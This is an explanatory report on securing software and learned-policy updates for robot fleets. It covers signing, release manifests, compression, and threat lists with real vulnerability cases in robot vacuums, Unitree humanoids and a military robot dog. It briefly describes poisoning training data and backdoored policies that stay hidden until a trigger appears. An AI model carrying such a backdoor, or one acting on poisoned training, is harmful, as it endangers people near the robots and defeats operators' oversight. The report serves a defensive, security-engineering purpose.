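# Securing software and AI policy updates for fleets of robots

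## What is sent to a robot fleet, and who relies on it

A robot update is a set of files that replaces or adds to the files a robot already runs on. Robots that get their updates from the same source form a fleet. Makers of warehouse arms, humanoids, drones and driverless cars often send updates wirelessly (called over-the-air updates), and they usually send the same release to every robot of a model. This lets a maker fix a fault in thousands of robots overnight, but it also spreads a bad release just as fast.

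For most of robotics' history, the files sent to robots held code, instructions that programmers wrote and other programmers could read. Many robots now also run a policy, a learned program that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. A policy is usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network. A maker can therefore change what a robot does by sending new weights, without changing any code.

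### The layers of a robot's software

The lowest layer of software consists of the boot code, which a processor runs first after power-on, and the firmware, small programs inside parts such as cameras, batteries and motor drives. Anyone who controls the boot code also controls what loads after it, including the programs that would look for tampering. Control of a motor drive's firmware is enough to move a joint against the commands of higher-level software. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid security, lists signed boot images among the defences against attackers who overwrite motor controllers.

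A well-meant firmware update can also do harm. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical mobile robot arm that still completes 96% of its tasks after a camera firmware update. The deadline for each control cycle is 100 milliseconds. Before the update, 99% of cycles finished within 72 milliseconds, but afterwards the 99% mark rises to 128. The arm therefore sometimes acts on outdated images, and someone checking only the success rate would not notice.

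The operating system and middleware run above the firmware, allocating processor time and carrying messages between programs. A change to either can delay a message, lose it, or open a network connection that was previously closed. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that one humanoid ran a motion controller, a program that estimates the robot's state, voice and chat services, and two update programs. The update service and a robot-state service kept persistent connections to outside servers.

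Motion control turns a target, such as a hand position, into motor commands many times a second. A bad change makes a robot overshoot, stumble or push too hard. The safety controller is a separate, simpler system that limits speed, force or position whatever the policy commands, so a mistake in it removes the protection against mistakes in other parts of the system. The right way to stop also depends on the situation. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a moving base may brake, while a loaded gripper may need to keep holding and a joint that carries weight may need controlled braking. If an update made every stop a power cut, the robot would drop its load.

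At the top is the policy, along with three things that people easily mistake for details. Input processing crops and rescales camera images before the network receives them; a change there feeds the network pictures unlike those in its training. Calibration records where each robot's own cameras and joints really are, so a wrong value makes the arm reach to one side of its target. Settings include the scaling that converts the network's output into physical movement. A network typically emits a number *z* for each direction of motion, and the robot computes the movement as

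*a* = *q*₀₁ + *z* (*q*₉₉ − *q*₀₁),

where *q*₀₁ and *q*₉₉ are a low and a high value taken from the training data. Suppose *z* is 0.5. With values of 0 and 10 millimetres the arm moves 5 millimetres; with 0 and 40 it moves 20.

In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) tested the effect of such a mix-up. He took 28 recorded demonstrations that succeed in a simulator and converted their movements with scaling values from a related dataset. Only 2 still succeeded. Moving the values part of the way towards the wrong ones gave 17, then 7, then 0 successes. These numbers do not carry over directly to a working robot, because the replay used fixed movements and a live policy might correct some of its errors. But the test does show that identical weights can produce different movements, which an inspector who compares only the weights will miss.

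### How weights differ from code

Size is the plainest difference. A policy with three billion weights, at two bytes each, fills six gigabytes.

The more serious difference is that nobody can review weights by reading them. The humanoid maker Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that one neural network, trained partly on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ for whole-body control. An engineer can read that much code, though slowly, and can find the line that caps the length of a step and check whether a new version changed it, but the network has no such line. Two versions of the network may differ slightly in nearly every number, and a list of the differences gives almost no hint of what the robot will now do, so reviewers have to run the policy and watch the robot.

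Makers can also replace only some of a model's weights. In *SwarmUpdate*, Geng, Givigi and colleagues (2025) retrained only the last parts of an image-recognition network for drones and sent just the changes. Freezing seven of the network's eight layers cut the update's size by 73.3%, but accuracy fell from 72.7% to 67.6%. Each drone adds the changes to the weights it already has, so the result is correct only if the drone started from the right version.

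*The Robot Data Factory* (2026) assumes that a planned fleet of 120 robots will get a new model every 30 days. Two experiments have already updated their models much more often.

### Fleets that learn while they work

The robot company AgiBot described the first of these in January 2026, in *SOP* (2026), short for Scalable Online Post-training. Ten two-armed robots shared one policy. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes, and the loop ran as follows:

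1. Each robot records its attempt at a task, called an episode. A human supervisor takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the recording includes the correction.
2. When the episode ends, the robot uploads the recording to cloud storage.
3. Training computers mix new recordings with older demonstrations and adjust the weights.
4. After every 25 training steps they publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. It takes up about 780 megabytes, because the training leaves the policy's large language component alone and the system sends only the parts that changed.
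5. Each robot fetches the newest checkpoint, typically within seconds to tens of seconds, and switches to it between episodes. Its next recordings come from the new policy.

After three hours of this training, the policy succeeded in 94% of restocking trials, 96% of laundry trials and 98% of box trials. The policy learned faster with more robots. On restocking alone, reaching 80% success took 173.6 minutes with one robot and 71.7 minutes with four.

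The system is an impressive demonstration of learning but an incomplete update channel. The designers say they delay each update until an episode ends so that a mid-task switch doesn't spoil the recordings. Their algorithm sends adjusted weights to every robot without testing them first, and a new robot can join the fleet just by connecting to the message queue. These choices are reasonable for an experiment in which supervisors stood ready to take over. A warehouse that copied the design without the supervisors would have no one to intervene if a bad training step made a robot arm move unsafely.

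In October 2026 a team from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI reported a larger version in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. Up to 96 robots trained a shared policy for one task at a time. People had supplied demonstrations and corrections to build the starting policies. After that, operators only marked each episode as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watched for danger. The method trains the policy more often on moments from successful episodes that resemble the seconds before a failure.

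The team tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had contributed no training data. The average success rate across five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. On the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, 96 robots collected 9,834 episodes in one working day, and the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

With only eight robots contributing, the new policies for packing phones and assembling a stool did worse than the ones they replaced. Updating more often was not always better. In phone-packing runs with 16 robots, sending new weights every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success, and sending them every 100 steps gave 75.0%. These figures measure only task success, such as whether the phone ends up in the box, so they would be the same even if the arm had become rougher with a hand in its way.

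The robots in *SOP* download the policy's weights, but in the 96-robot system the policy runs on cloud servers. Each robot sends camera images and joint readings to a server, which returns a short sequence of movements. New weights on the servers change how the robots behave without anything being installed on them, so a check that each robot makes at installation would have nothing to examine. In both systems, an attacker who could insert false recordings into the training data might shape the next policy without touching the update, an attack known as poisoning.

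### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A robot that receives a file needs to check that the file came from the maker unaltered. The standard method combines a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with a pair of keys. The maker keeps one key secret and makes the other public.

In a toy example, an update consists of one number, 500, the top speed of an arm in millimetres per second. The update's hash is the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 5. The maker's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7.

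- **Signing.** The maker raises the hash to the power of the secret key and again takes the remainder: 5⁷ is 78,125, which leaves 14. The maker sends 500 together with the signature, 14.
- **Checking.** The robot raises the signature to the power of 3, from the public key: 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5. It also computes the hash of 500 for itself and gets 5. The two agree, and the robot accepts the file.
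- **Tampering.** An attacker changes 500 to 900 on the way. The hash of 900 is 9, the signature still yields 5, and the robot rejects the file.

With numbers this small, the scheme gives no security. The number 533 also has the hash 5, so the maker's signature would also be valid for it, and anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the secret key. Real systems of this type, called RSA, use numbers more than 600 digits long. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so many that nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash.

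The robot still has to check that the public key, 33 and 3, belongs to the maker and not to the attacker. It does this with a certificate, a short statement that a given public key belongs to a given organisation, signed with a more senior key. The maker builds the senior public key into the robot at the factory as part of the root of trust, which is the hardware or code that the robot relies on without checking. The maker can then change its everyday signing key by issuing a new certificate, without recalling any robots.

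A valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key signed these exact bytes. It does not show whether anyone tested them, and it covers only the files the maker included. In Tai's experiment, a signature on the weights would have remained valid throughout, which is one reason to use a release manifest, a signed list of everything in the update.

### Who relies on an update

The maker decides what to release and holds the signing key, but it rarely writes everything in the package. Component suppliers provide the firmware for cameras, drives and batteries. The maker relies on this code but may never have read it. The suppliers, in turn, rely on the maker to combine their parts in ways they have tested.

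A fleet operator, such as a warehouse company or a robotaxi service, may choose when its machines stop work to update. It is responsible to its workers and customers for how the machines behave afterward, and it relies largely on the maker's account of what changed. A private owner gets less information, perhaps only a message on a screen or nothing at all. Bystanders, such as pedestrians or visiting children, get the least. They have not agreed to anything and cannot postpone the update, but they may be within reach of a robot's arm.

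In many countries, a regulator examines a road vehicle model before the maker may sell it, but the maker may replace the examined software within a month. No outside examiner could review every version at the pace of *SOP*, which has a checkpoint every 25 training steps. Any outside check would have to cover the process that produces the versions, or set limits that apply to all of them.

### Authentic updates and safe updates

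All of these people need to know whether an update is the one the maker released and whether it behaves safely. A signature check can confirm that it is the maker's release, quickly and almost with certainty, as long as the signing key has stayed secret. Judging whether it behaves safely takes tests, trials and experience in the field, because no calculation on the file can establish that. Some doubt about safety always remains.

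An update can come from the real manufacturer and still be unsafe. On 10 October 2025, some owners of Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids installed an over-the-air update for Uconnect, the car's infotainment system. They soon reported error messages and sudden losses of power while driving, according to Cars.com's *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue* (2025). The manufacturer, FCA US, told owners in its *Important Safety Recall* that the new software could disrupt communication between the car's telematics unit, which handles its wireless connections, and the processor that runs the hybrid drive. That processor could then reset on the road and cut drive power. In its report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company named itself as the manufacturer of the faulty component and listed no advance warning for drivers. The recall covered more than 24,200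 cars. Even a perfect signature check would have accepted the update, because it came from the manufacturer.

Conversely, a robot can reject a file that may be safe. Suppose a warehouse engineer, worried about a crowded aisle, lowers the arm's top speed from 500 to 300, and the arm passes every safety test that the original passed. The slower arm may well be safer, but the maker never released that file. Its hash is 3 and the signature still yields 5, so the robot rejects the file, as it did the one that set the speed to 900.

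## Ways an update channel can make a fleet unsafe

An update channel includes everything that can change a fleet's behaviour remotely, from the training data to the program on each robot that installs new releases. A security team draws up a threat list by following the channel from start to finish and identifying each point where someone could interfere. For each point, the team records what an attacker would gain, how many robots the attacker could reach, and which later check could catch the attack.

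A check can catch tampering only if it runs after the tampering happens. If someone alters a policy's weights before the maker signs them, the signature will be valid, and only tests of the robot's behaviour can reveal the change. If someone alters them after signing, every robot that checks signatures will reject the file without any behaviour test. The team should also note who can switch off each check, since an attacker who controls a check can bypass it.

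### Training data, build systems and signing keys

Poisoned training data can change the behaviour of every robot that installs the next policy, and the change may survive in later versions trained from the same weights. Behaviour tests could catch the change, but they are less likely to catch a backdoor, which stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. If the tests miss either one, a safety controller can still cap the robot's speed or force. *SoK* cites experiments in which researchers used externally sourced components to attack models that guide robot arms, a method known as a supply-chain attack.

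The build system is the set of computers that turns code and trained weights into a finished update. An attacker who breaks into it can put anything into the release, and the maker will sign it and send it to the whole fleet. To catch this, the maker can build the same release on a separate set of computers and compare the hashes. This works better for code than for weights, because two training runs on the same data rarely produce exactly the same weights. For weights, the maker can record a hash when training ends and check that the packaged copy has the same hash.

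An attacker who steals the signing key can sign any file as the maker, and the ordinary signature check will accept it. The attacker still has to deliver the file, so with the key alone they may reach few robots, but if they also control the update server they can reach the whole fleet. As a further check, robots could require a second signature from a key kept elsewhere, or an entry in a transparency log, a public record where the maker would notice a release it never made.

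### Update servers and cloud accounts

An attacker who controls the update server but not the signing key cannot alter a release unnoticed. But the attacker can withhold a security fix from every robot that uses the server, or send them all an old, genuine release with a known flaw. An anti-rollback counter, a hardware number that can only increase, blocks the old release. A robot can also raise an alarm if it goes too long without receiving a fresh signed message. These defenses don't help when the policy runs in the cloud, as it did in the 96-robot experiment.

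Many robots also take commands from their maker's cloud service. The service has to check who is sending a command and whether that sender may command this particular robot. SharkNinja's service did only the first check properly. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart a Shark robot vacuum and extracted the certificate that identifies it to the company's cloud service on Amazon's servers. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that he needed physical access to that one vacuum but could then work remotely. The service let him use the certificate to command other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon region, a group of data centres in one part of the world.

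He tested this only on vacuums he had bought. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, he gained control of a second model and watched its live camera feed. The flaw also exposed stored maps of homes and Wi-Fi passwords.

The much larger number that made the case known comes from 24 hours of observation in one region. In that time tokay0 saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those machines, or 44%, answered a probe in a way that suggested they supported remote commands. He did not take over those machines or test whether he could, so the figure is not a count of hacked vacuums. The total number that support remote commands could be higher, because the count covers one region on one day and leaves out any machine that was switched off. The figure also doesn't show how many vacuums carried a certificate with the same excessive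 permissions, which tokay0 said was even harder to find out.

SharkNinja fixed the flaw on its own servers, so owners had nothing to install. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) dates the fix to 20 July 2026, more than four months after tokay0 says he reported the problem. The robots' installers could not have caught this attack, because it used commands rather than updates. SharkNinja might have caught it by watching for a single certificate being used to address thousands of machines.

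DJI had made a similar mistake with its Romo vacuums. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his own Romo with a game controller when DJI's servers accepted him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras and listened through their microphones. He reported the flaw, and DJI patched it within weeks.

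### The robot's own installer

The installer is the last program that can refuse a bad file before it is installed. An attacker who gets past it controls what the robot runs, but usually has to reach each robot separately or break into the update server as well. After installation, only a check at startup or attestation (signed evidence of what the robot has loaded) could catch the file.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* that several lines of ECOVACS robot vacuums downloaded code without checking its integrity, so an attacker could have sent them malicious updates. Owners needed to install specific newer software versions to be protected.

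Unitree, a Chinese maker of low-cost humanoids and robot dogs, encrypted its updates, but an attacker could obtain the key material. Encryption hides a file's contents, and if a robot holds the secret key that opens its updates, anyone who extracts that key may be able to make new updates that the robot can also open. A public key for checking signatures can't be used to sign new updates. The entry for this flaw in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), warns that robots could trust altered firmware. The entry apparently covers Unitree's whole range as of 26 February 2026, and it notes that there was no publicly documented way to insert such firmware without the owner's knowledge.

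Fixes also reach robots only if the installer works. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws in Unitree's Go2 robot dog that gave an attacker full control. Unitree sent an over-the-air update for one of them in February 2026. The other will probably stay open in the EDU versions because of what they have to offer users, so a university with both EDU and other Go2s may have some robots that no update will repair.

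### Nearby robots and people

Someone near a robot that accepts Bluetooth or Wi-Fi messages may be able to attack it wirelessly. If that robot can then attack others in range, the attack can spread from robot to robot without using the maker's servers. Security researchers call a flaw that allows this wormable.

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in the Bluetooth service that owners use to connect Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. The robots relied on built-in keys that an outsider could learn, and the service acted on text it had not checked. These flaws gave attackers full control of Go2 and B2 robot dogs and G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The researchers said the attack could spread from robot to robot, but their published demonstration only restarted one. Similarly,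 CISA's assessment in GCVE's *CVE-2025-60017* (2025) was that one of the flaws could be exploited automatically and with total effect, but that the evidence of exploitation was a proof of concept.

Makris also warned that an attacker could block new firmware without the owner noticing. That would be worse than an ordinary break-in because the manufacturer's fixes would never take effect. The researchers first wrote to Unitree in May and say it stopped answering in July. On 29 September, after they had gone public, Unitree announced it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

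Olivier Laflamme's UniBLEed, published on 27 August 2026, affected the G1 EDU humanoid. Each robot had its own secret key this time, but Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. An attacker within Bluetooth range could use the key and other flaws in the robot's software to take over the computer that controls its movement. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's list of possible consequences, which includes replacing the robot's AI models and disabling collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). An attacker who replaced the models would change the robot's policy without using the update channel, so the signature check at installation would never run.

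The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) points out that Laflamme's test of UniBLEed involved two robots in one room. That is enough to show that one robot can attack another, but not how far the attack would spread through a busy warehouse, where robots move about, lose signal and run different software versions. The test therefore doesn't establish the claim, repeated by the Bluetooth newsletter Novel Bits, that UniBLEed could pass from one G1 to the next indefinitely.

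Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in the summer of 2026, before Laflamme published. That stopped the attack he had demonstrated, though someone who already held a robot's key could still use the remaining flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that firmware released on 1 September is supposed to block the rest of the attack, but that Laflamme has not checked it.

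The Vision 60, a robot dog that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams, had three flaws caused by missing logins and unprotected messages, with no reported fix. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch through its cameras or trigger its emergency stop, and a modified app could join the operator's session unnoticed. *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity agency INCIBE, describes the third flaw, which let an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control. Nothing in the advisory suggests that the attack spreads from robot to robot. If an attack succeeds, the most useful safeguard for people nearby would be a separate stop button on the robot, wired so that no network message can override it.

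### Insiders and the maker

An insider already has permission to do some things that an outside attacker would have to break in to do. An engineer who can approve releases may reach the whole fleet, whereas a warehouse supervisor with a control console may reach only the robots in that warehouse. Requiring a second person to approve each release helps if that person checks the test results before signing. Engineers also should not have access to the test records for their own releases.

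Insiders can also do harm by leaking information. Laflamme sent Unitree a private report on the Go2 flaws, and in November 2025 a researcher at a Chinese security lab posted it on X while robots were still vulnerable. Laflamme believes the researcher made an honest mistake, but the report had left Unitree without his consent.

The maker can do everything on this list without breaking in. A government might order it to add a way of watching customers, or its managers might skip a safety test to meet a sales deadline. It could send the resulting update to every robot or only to one customer's robots, which would be harder for outsiders to notice. Operators can't rely on the maker's own checks in these cases, but they can delay an update and test it first. A transparency log can also expose an update sent to only one customer, if robots refuse any update missing from the log.

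Outsiders often cannot tell whether a maker left a way in deliberately. Vulners, a site that collects vulnerability records, lists a hidden, permanent backdoor in version 2.3.9 of the software for Yarbo's yard robots. (Here a backdoor is a secret means of access, not hidden behaviour in a policy.) Makris, who had earlier found one in Unitree's Go1, asked whether such flaws were intentional or the result of sloppy work and concluded that "Both answers are equally bad." He is right as far as the threat list goes, because an attacker can use either, but intent matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust the maker's next update. Whether such flaws are intentional is also one of the concerns surrounding the US restriction on foreign-made robots.

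### Two ways to reach 10,000 robots

If 10,000 identical robots each check the update server once an hour, at evenly spread times, an attacker who holds the signing key and controls the server can reach half of them in 30 minutes and all of them in an hour.

Now suppose that the attacker has only a Bluetooth flaw and one compromised robot. Each robot comes within range of four others a day, and one attempt in four succeeds, so at first each compromised robot adds one more per day. The growth slows as compromised robots increasingly meet others that are already compromised. If any robot is equally likely to meet any other, the number compromised after *t* days is

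*I*(*t*) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) *e*^(−*rt*)),

where *N* is 10,000 and *r*, the number each one adds per day at the start, is 1. This gives about 20 robots after three days, 990 after seven and 5,000 after a little over nine.

Robots in real fleets mix much less. Suppose the 10,000 robots work in 200 warehouses, 50 in each, and each affected warehouse sends one robot to another warehouse every 30 days. The attack may spread through the first warehouse within about a week, but it reaches other warehouses only when robots move between them. It therefore takes about 30 × ln 199, or 159, days to affect half the warehouses.

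| Situation | Robots compromised after one day | Time to reach half the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Central push to all robots | 10,000 | 30 minutes |
| Central push, first day limited to 100 robots | 100 | Just over a day, unless someone stops it |
| Robot-to-robot spread, free mixing | About 3 | 9 days |
| The same, with half the robots already patched | About 2 | Never; 2,500 after 17 days |
| Robot-to-robot spread, 200 separate warehouses | About 3 | More than 5 months |

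The rates are invented, and TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that real spread depends on how owners configure, patch and use their robots. But changing the rates does not change which defences work. Switching off Bluetooth after setup, giving every robot its own key and keeping sites apart slow the spread between robots but do nothing against a central push. A staged rollout slows a central push if the attacker cannot change the rollout settings and the harm shows up in the first 100 robots. Requiring a second signature can stop the push.

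The defences can also interfere with each other. Suppose the maker has a fix ready on day three, when about 20 robots are compromised. Sending it to every robot at once can protect the clean ones within the hour. If the fix doesn't reach most of the fleet until day seven, about 990 robots will be compromised, and some may refuse the fix and need a technician. The maker therefore needs a faster route for urgent repairs, but an attacker who steals the key would also want to use that route.

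### What the flaw database counts

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first figures, which use data up to 16 November:

- Attackers could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only 8 required touching the hardware.
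- Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) were open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user.
- The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of those 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.
- It judged that 81 of the 255 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety.

The low share of confirmed fixes is the most worrying figure, but it doesn't mean that half of all robots are vulnerable, because each record is a flaw that may affect five robots or half a million. Makers may have fixed some flaws without announcing it, and some owners may never have installed the fixes that makers announced. The records also depend on which robots researchers can get. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable.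 A maker of expensive robots that few outsiders can buy may have a short list of known flaws only because few researchers have tested its robots.

The security company VicOne helped to build the database, and it benefits when robots look insecure because it sells robot security. VicOne describes the community as "vendor-neutral", but according to the community's listing on CTFtime, a site for hacking competitions, the researchers behind VicOne's own Lab R7 organise the group's hacking village. Others can still check the counts because the database is open, but the estimate of physical danger rests on the group's own judgement.

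### Demonstrated attacks and feared ones

Researchers have taken full control of their own robots over Bluetooth, used one Shark vacuum's certificate to send commands to another, and spread an attack from one humanoid robot to another. In the DJI case, an outsider accidentally gained access to thousands of strangers' machines. More frightening scenarios, such as a chain reaction through a warehouse or a hijacked police robot dog, are still predictions.

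No published account of these cases describes a confirmed hostile update to a robot fleet. *SoK* found no major publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids as of 2025, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw. This is only modestly reassuring, because an attacker who only watched through the cameras might go unnoticed, and most owners cannot check what their robots are running.

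Attackers now need less skill as well. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI tools can automate work that once required deep knowledge of robot software, based on tests on consumer robots including a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. AI tools also help defenders. In December 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for security chips, and a patch is now available. A patch helps a robot fleet only once it reaches the robots, which requires an update channel that still works.

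## Packaging and signing new weights

Before signing an update, a maker has to decide what the signature will cover. In an example from *Physical AI*, laboratory robots get a new policy for opening vial caps, and the release manifest covers the weights, input processing, action units and scaling, controller code and gains, drive firmware and supported hardware. The maker should sign all of these together because it tests them as a set.

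### A manifest for a robot arm

The manifest below is for an imaginary arm. It shows only the first four characters of each hash; a full SHA-256 hash has 64.

| Item | Entry | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 42, replaces 41 | Installing an older release by mistake |
| Install before | 31 March 2027 | Someone delivering this release long after it is out of date |
| Weights | Three files: 9c41, e07b, 22d8 | Altered or missing weights |
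| Input processing | Hash 5fa3; wrist camera first, then overhead | Swapped or wrongly cropped images |
| Action units | Joint angles in degrees, zero at mid-range | Numbers that mean a different position |
| Action scaling | Hash b816 | Movements that are too large or too small |
| Controller | Code hash 03ce; shoulder gain 40, elbow gain 30 | A joint that pushes too hard or responds too weakly |
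| Drive firmware | 5.2.1 or 5.2.3 | Motor drives that handle commands differently |
| Hardware | Arm revision C or D, gripper revision 2 | Weights for a different body |
| Calibration | Procedure 7; joint zeros within 0.5° | An arm that reaches to one side |
| Late camera image | Hold position after 100 milliseconds | Acting on an outdated picture |

A gain sets how strongly a motor responds to each degree of error. The calibration entry gives a procedure and a tolerance but no measured values. Each robot stores its own values, and the installer checks that they are recent and within tolerance.

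The expiry date should block installation only. An arm that stopped working at midnight on 31 March could drop whatever it was holding.

### The right weights with the wrong convention

If a robot gets new weights but still interprets their output by the old action convention, *Physical AI* warns, even a useful correction that the policy has learned may come out as a movement nobody intended. A real change of convention shows how this could happen. LeRobot, Hugging Face's software library for robot learning, changed the way it measures joint angles. Hugging Face's *Backward compatibility* gives these conversions for two joints:

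new shoulder angle = 90° − old shoulder angle

new elbow angle = old elbow angle − 90°

Suppose a maker trains weights on the new convention and sends them to an arm whose software still uses the old one. The policy outputs a shoulder angle of 30° and an elbow angle of 10°, which correspond to 60° and 100° on the old scale. The arm moves to 30° and 10° on the old scale, so the shoulder is off by 30° and the elbow by 90°. If the forearm and hand together are 25 centimetres long, the elbow error alone puts the hand about 35 centimetres from its target.

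Now the policy lowers the shoulder command from 30° to 25° to correct a small error. Because the old scale runs the other way, the shoulder turns 5° in the wrong direction. The error grows, the policy may respond with a larger correction, and the arm moves further off. This happens even though the weights are exactly the ones the maker tested. Converting the commands would fix only half the problem, because the joint angles the policy reads need converting too.

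LeRobot also moved its scaling values out of the weights file and into separate processing files, so a hash of the weights file no longer covers them. A maker that went on signing only the weights file would have lost that protection without changing its signing procedure.

Comparing hashes shows that a scaling file has changed, but not how much the change matters. Tai proposes a check that converts a set of known movements with both the intended and the installed scaling values, then measures how much the results differ. The check requires neither the policy nor a moving robot. In one additional group of simulated tasks, each of four plausible but wrong sets of values cut successful replays from 28 to 0. A large difference is a good reason not to switch the robot on, though a small one doesn't show that the robot is safe.

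### Signing the list and checking it

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signed models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it covers weights, settings and other files with one signature. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, provides a free tool for it, documented in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). For the imaginary arm, the process would run as follows:

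1. **Hash.** The tool computes a hash of every file in the release folder, including the manifest.
2. **List.** It writes down each file's path and hash.
3. **Sign.** The maker signs the whole list. The tool stores the list, the signature and the material for checking it in a separate file, so the weights stay as they were.
4. **Verify.** The receiver checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes its own copies of the files and compares the results with the list. A single mismatch means rejection.

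Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a test in which the company signed a copy of an IBM language model, deleted one configuration file and ran the signature check again. The check failed, although the weights had not changed.

The format covers only files, so the robot's installer has to read the signed manifest and check that the robot is a revision C arm, that it has the right drive firmware and that the expiry date hasn't passed. That date has to be in the manifest because the expiry of a signing certificate doesn't retire a release. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes certificates that last just long enough to sign one model, with a public log entry that lets people verify the signature long afterwards.

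The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that recipients verify a model right after download and again just before loading it into memory. The second check catches changes made while the file was in storage. Neither check helps if an attacker has the signing key, so who holds that key and how the maker replaces it matter at least as much as the format.

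### Hashing in pieces and sending only part of a model

One hash is enough for a small model. For larger models, CoSAI recommends a hash for each file, and for extremely large ones, a hash for each portion of a file. Separate hashes let several processor cores work at once. If one core hashes 500 megabytes a second, a six-gigabyte policy takes 12 seconds on one core and about 3 on four. A robot can also skip files it doesn't use and download only the damaged pieces again.

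Signing each file separately is risky because, as Red Hat points out, people can mix files that each have a valid signature. Someone could put version 42's weights beside version 41's scaling file, and both signatures would pass. A single signature over the list of file hashes prevents this. Hashing each file separately also keeps updates small. If only the scaling file changes, the maker signs a new list and sends it with that one file, and the robot checks the full set.

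Sending only the changes to the weights takes more care because, as with the drones in *SwarmUpdate*, the result is correct only if the robot starts from the right version. The manifest should therefore include hashes of the starting weights, the changes and the finished weights. The robot checks the last hash after applying the changes.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that modifies a larger model. In the common method called LoRA, the robot computes

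*W*′ = *W* + *s* *BA*,

where *W* is a block of the original weights, *B* and *A* are two much thinner blocks, and *s* sets the strength of the change. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many, yet they can alter the output of the whole block. The signature on the original weights remains valid whatever the adapter does.

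The manifest therefore has to tie each adapter to one set of original weights and one value of *s*. It should also list which adapters a robot may use together, since two that work well separately may interfere with each other. *Physical AI* adds that an adapter doesn't by itself make a model's inputs and outputs fit a particular robot, so the manifest still needs separate entries for action units and scaling.

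### Weights compressed after signing

Makers often compress weights to fit a robot's memory, for example by storing each one in about 4 bits instead of 16. This technique, called quantization, produces a different file, so the original file's signature does not apply to the weights the robot runs.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular compressed models on Hugging Face, most of them language models. None recorded all the settings an outsider would need to repeat the compression exactly. When they tried to recreate eight compressed files from four models, the published information was enough for only one file. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor, and five on an Arm processor, the type in many robots. The missing settings were the level of compression for each part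 of the model and whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds.

An approximate match would not be enough. Liu and Tsai found that changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from the normal differences between computers, and their statistical test missed one carefully targeted change.

The simplest solution is for the maker to compress the weights, test the compressed version and sign it. CoSAI likewise calls for a new signature whenever someone compresses or retrains a model. If the robot has to do the compression, the manifest should specify the compression settings and include the hash of the expected result.

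The compressed policy needs its own behaviour tests even when every hash matches. In one language model, making compression repeatable across processors worsened predictions by only 0.06%. That result is weak evidence of how well a compressed policy will control a robot arm that is about to touch an object, when a tiny error in movement can matter. *Physical AI* recommends including the moments just before contact in the data used to tune the compression.

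### Records of where weights came from

A provenance record is a signed statement of how a file was made. In-toto, a common layout for these records, has one part for the files' hashes and another for the claim about them. The OpenSSF file list uses this layout. Records in the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework describe how software was built, and developers are adapting the framework for models.

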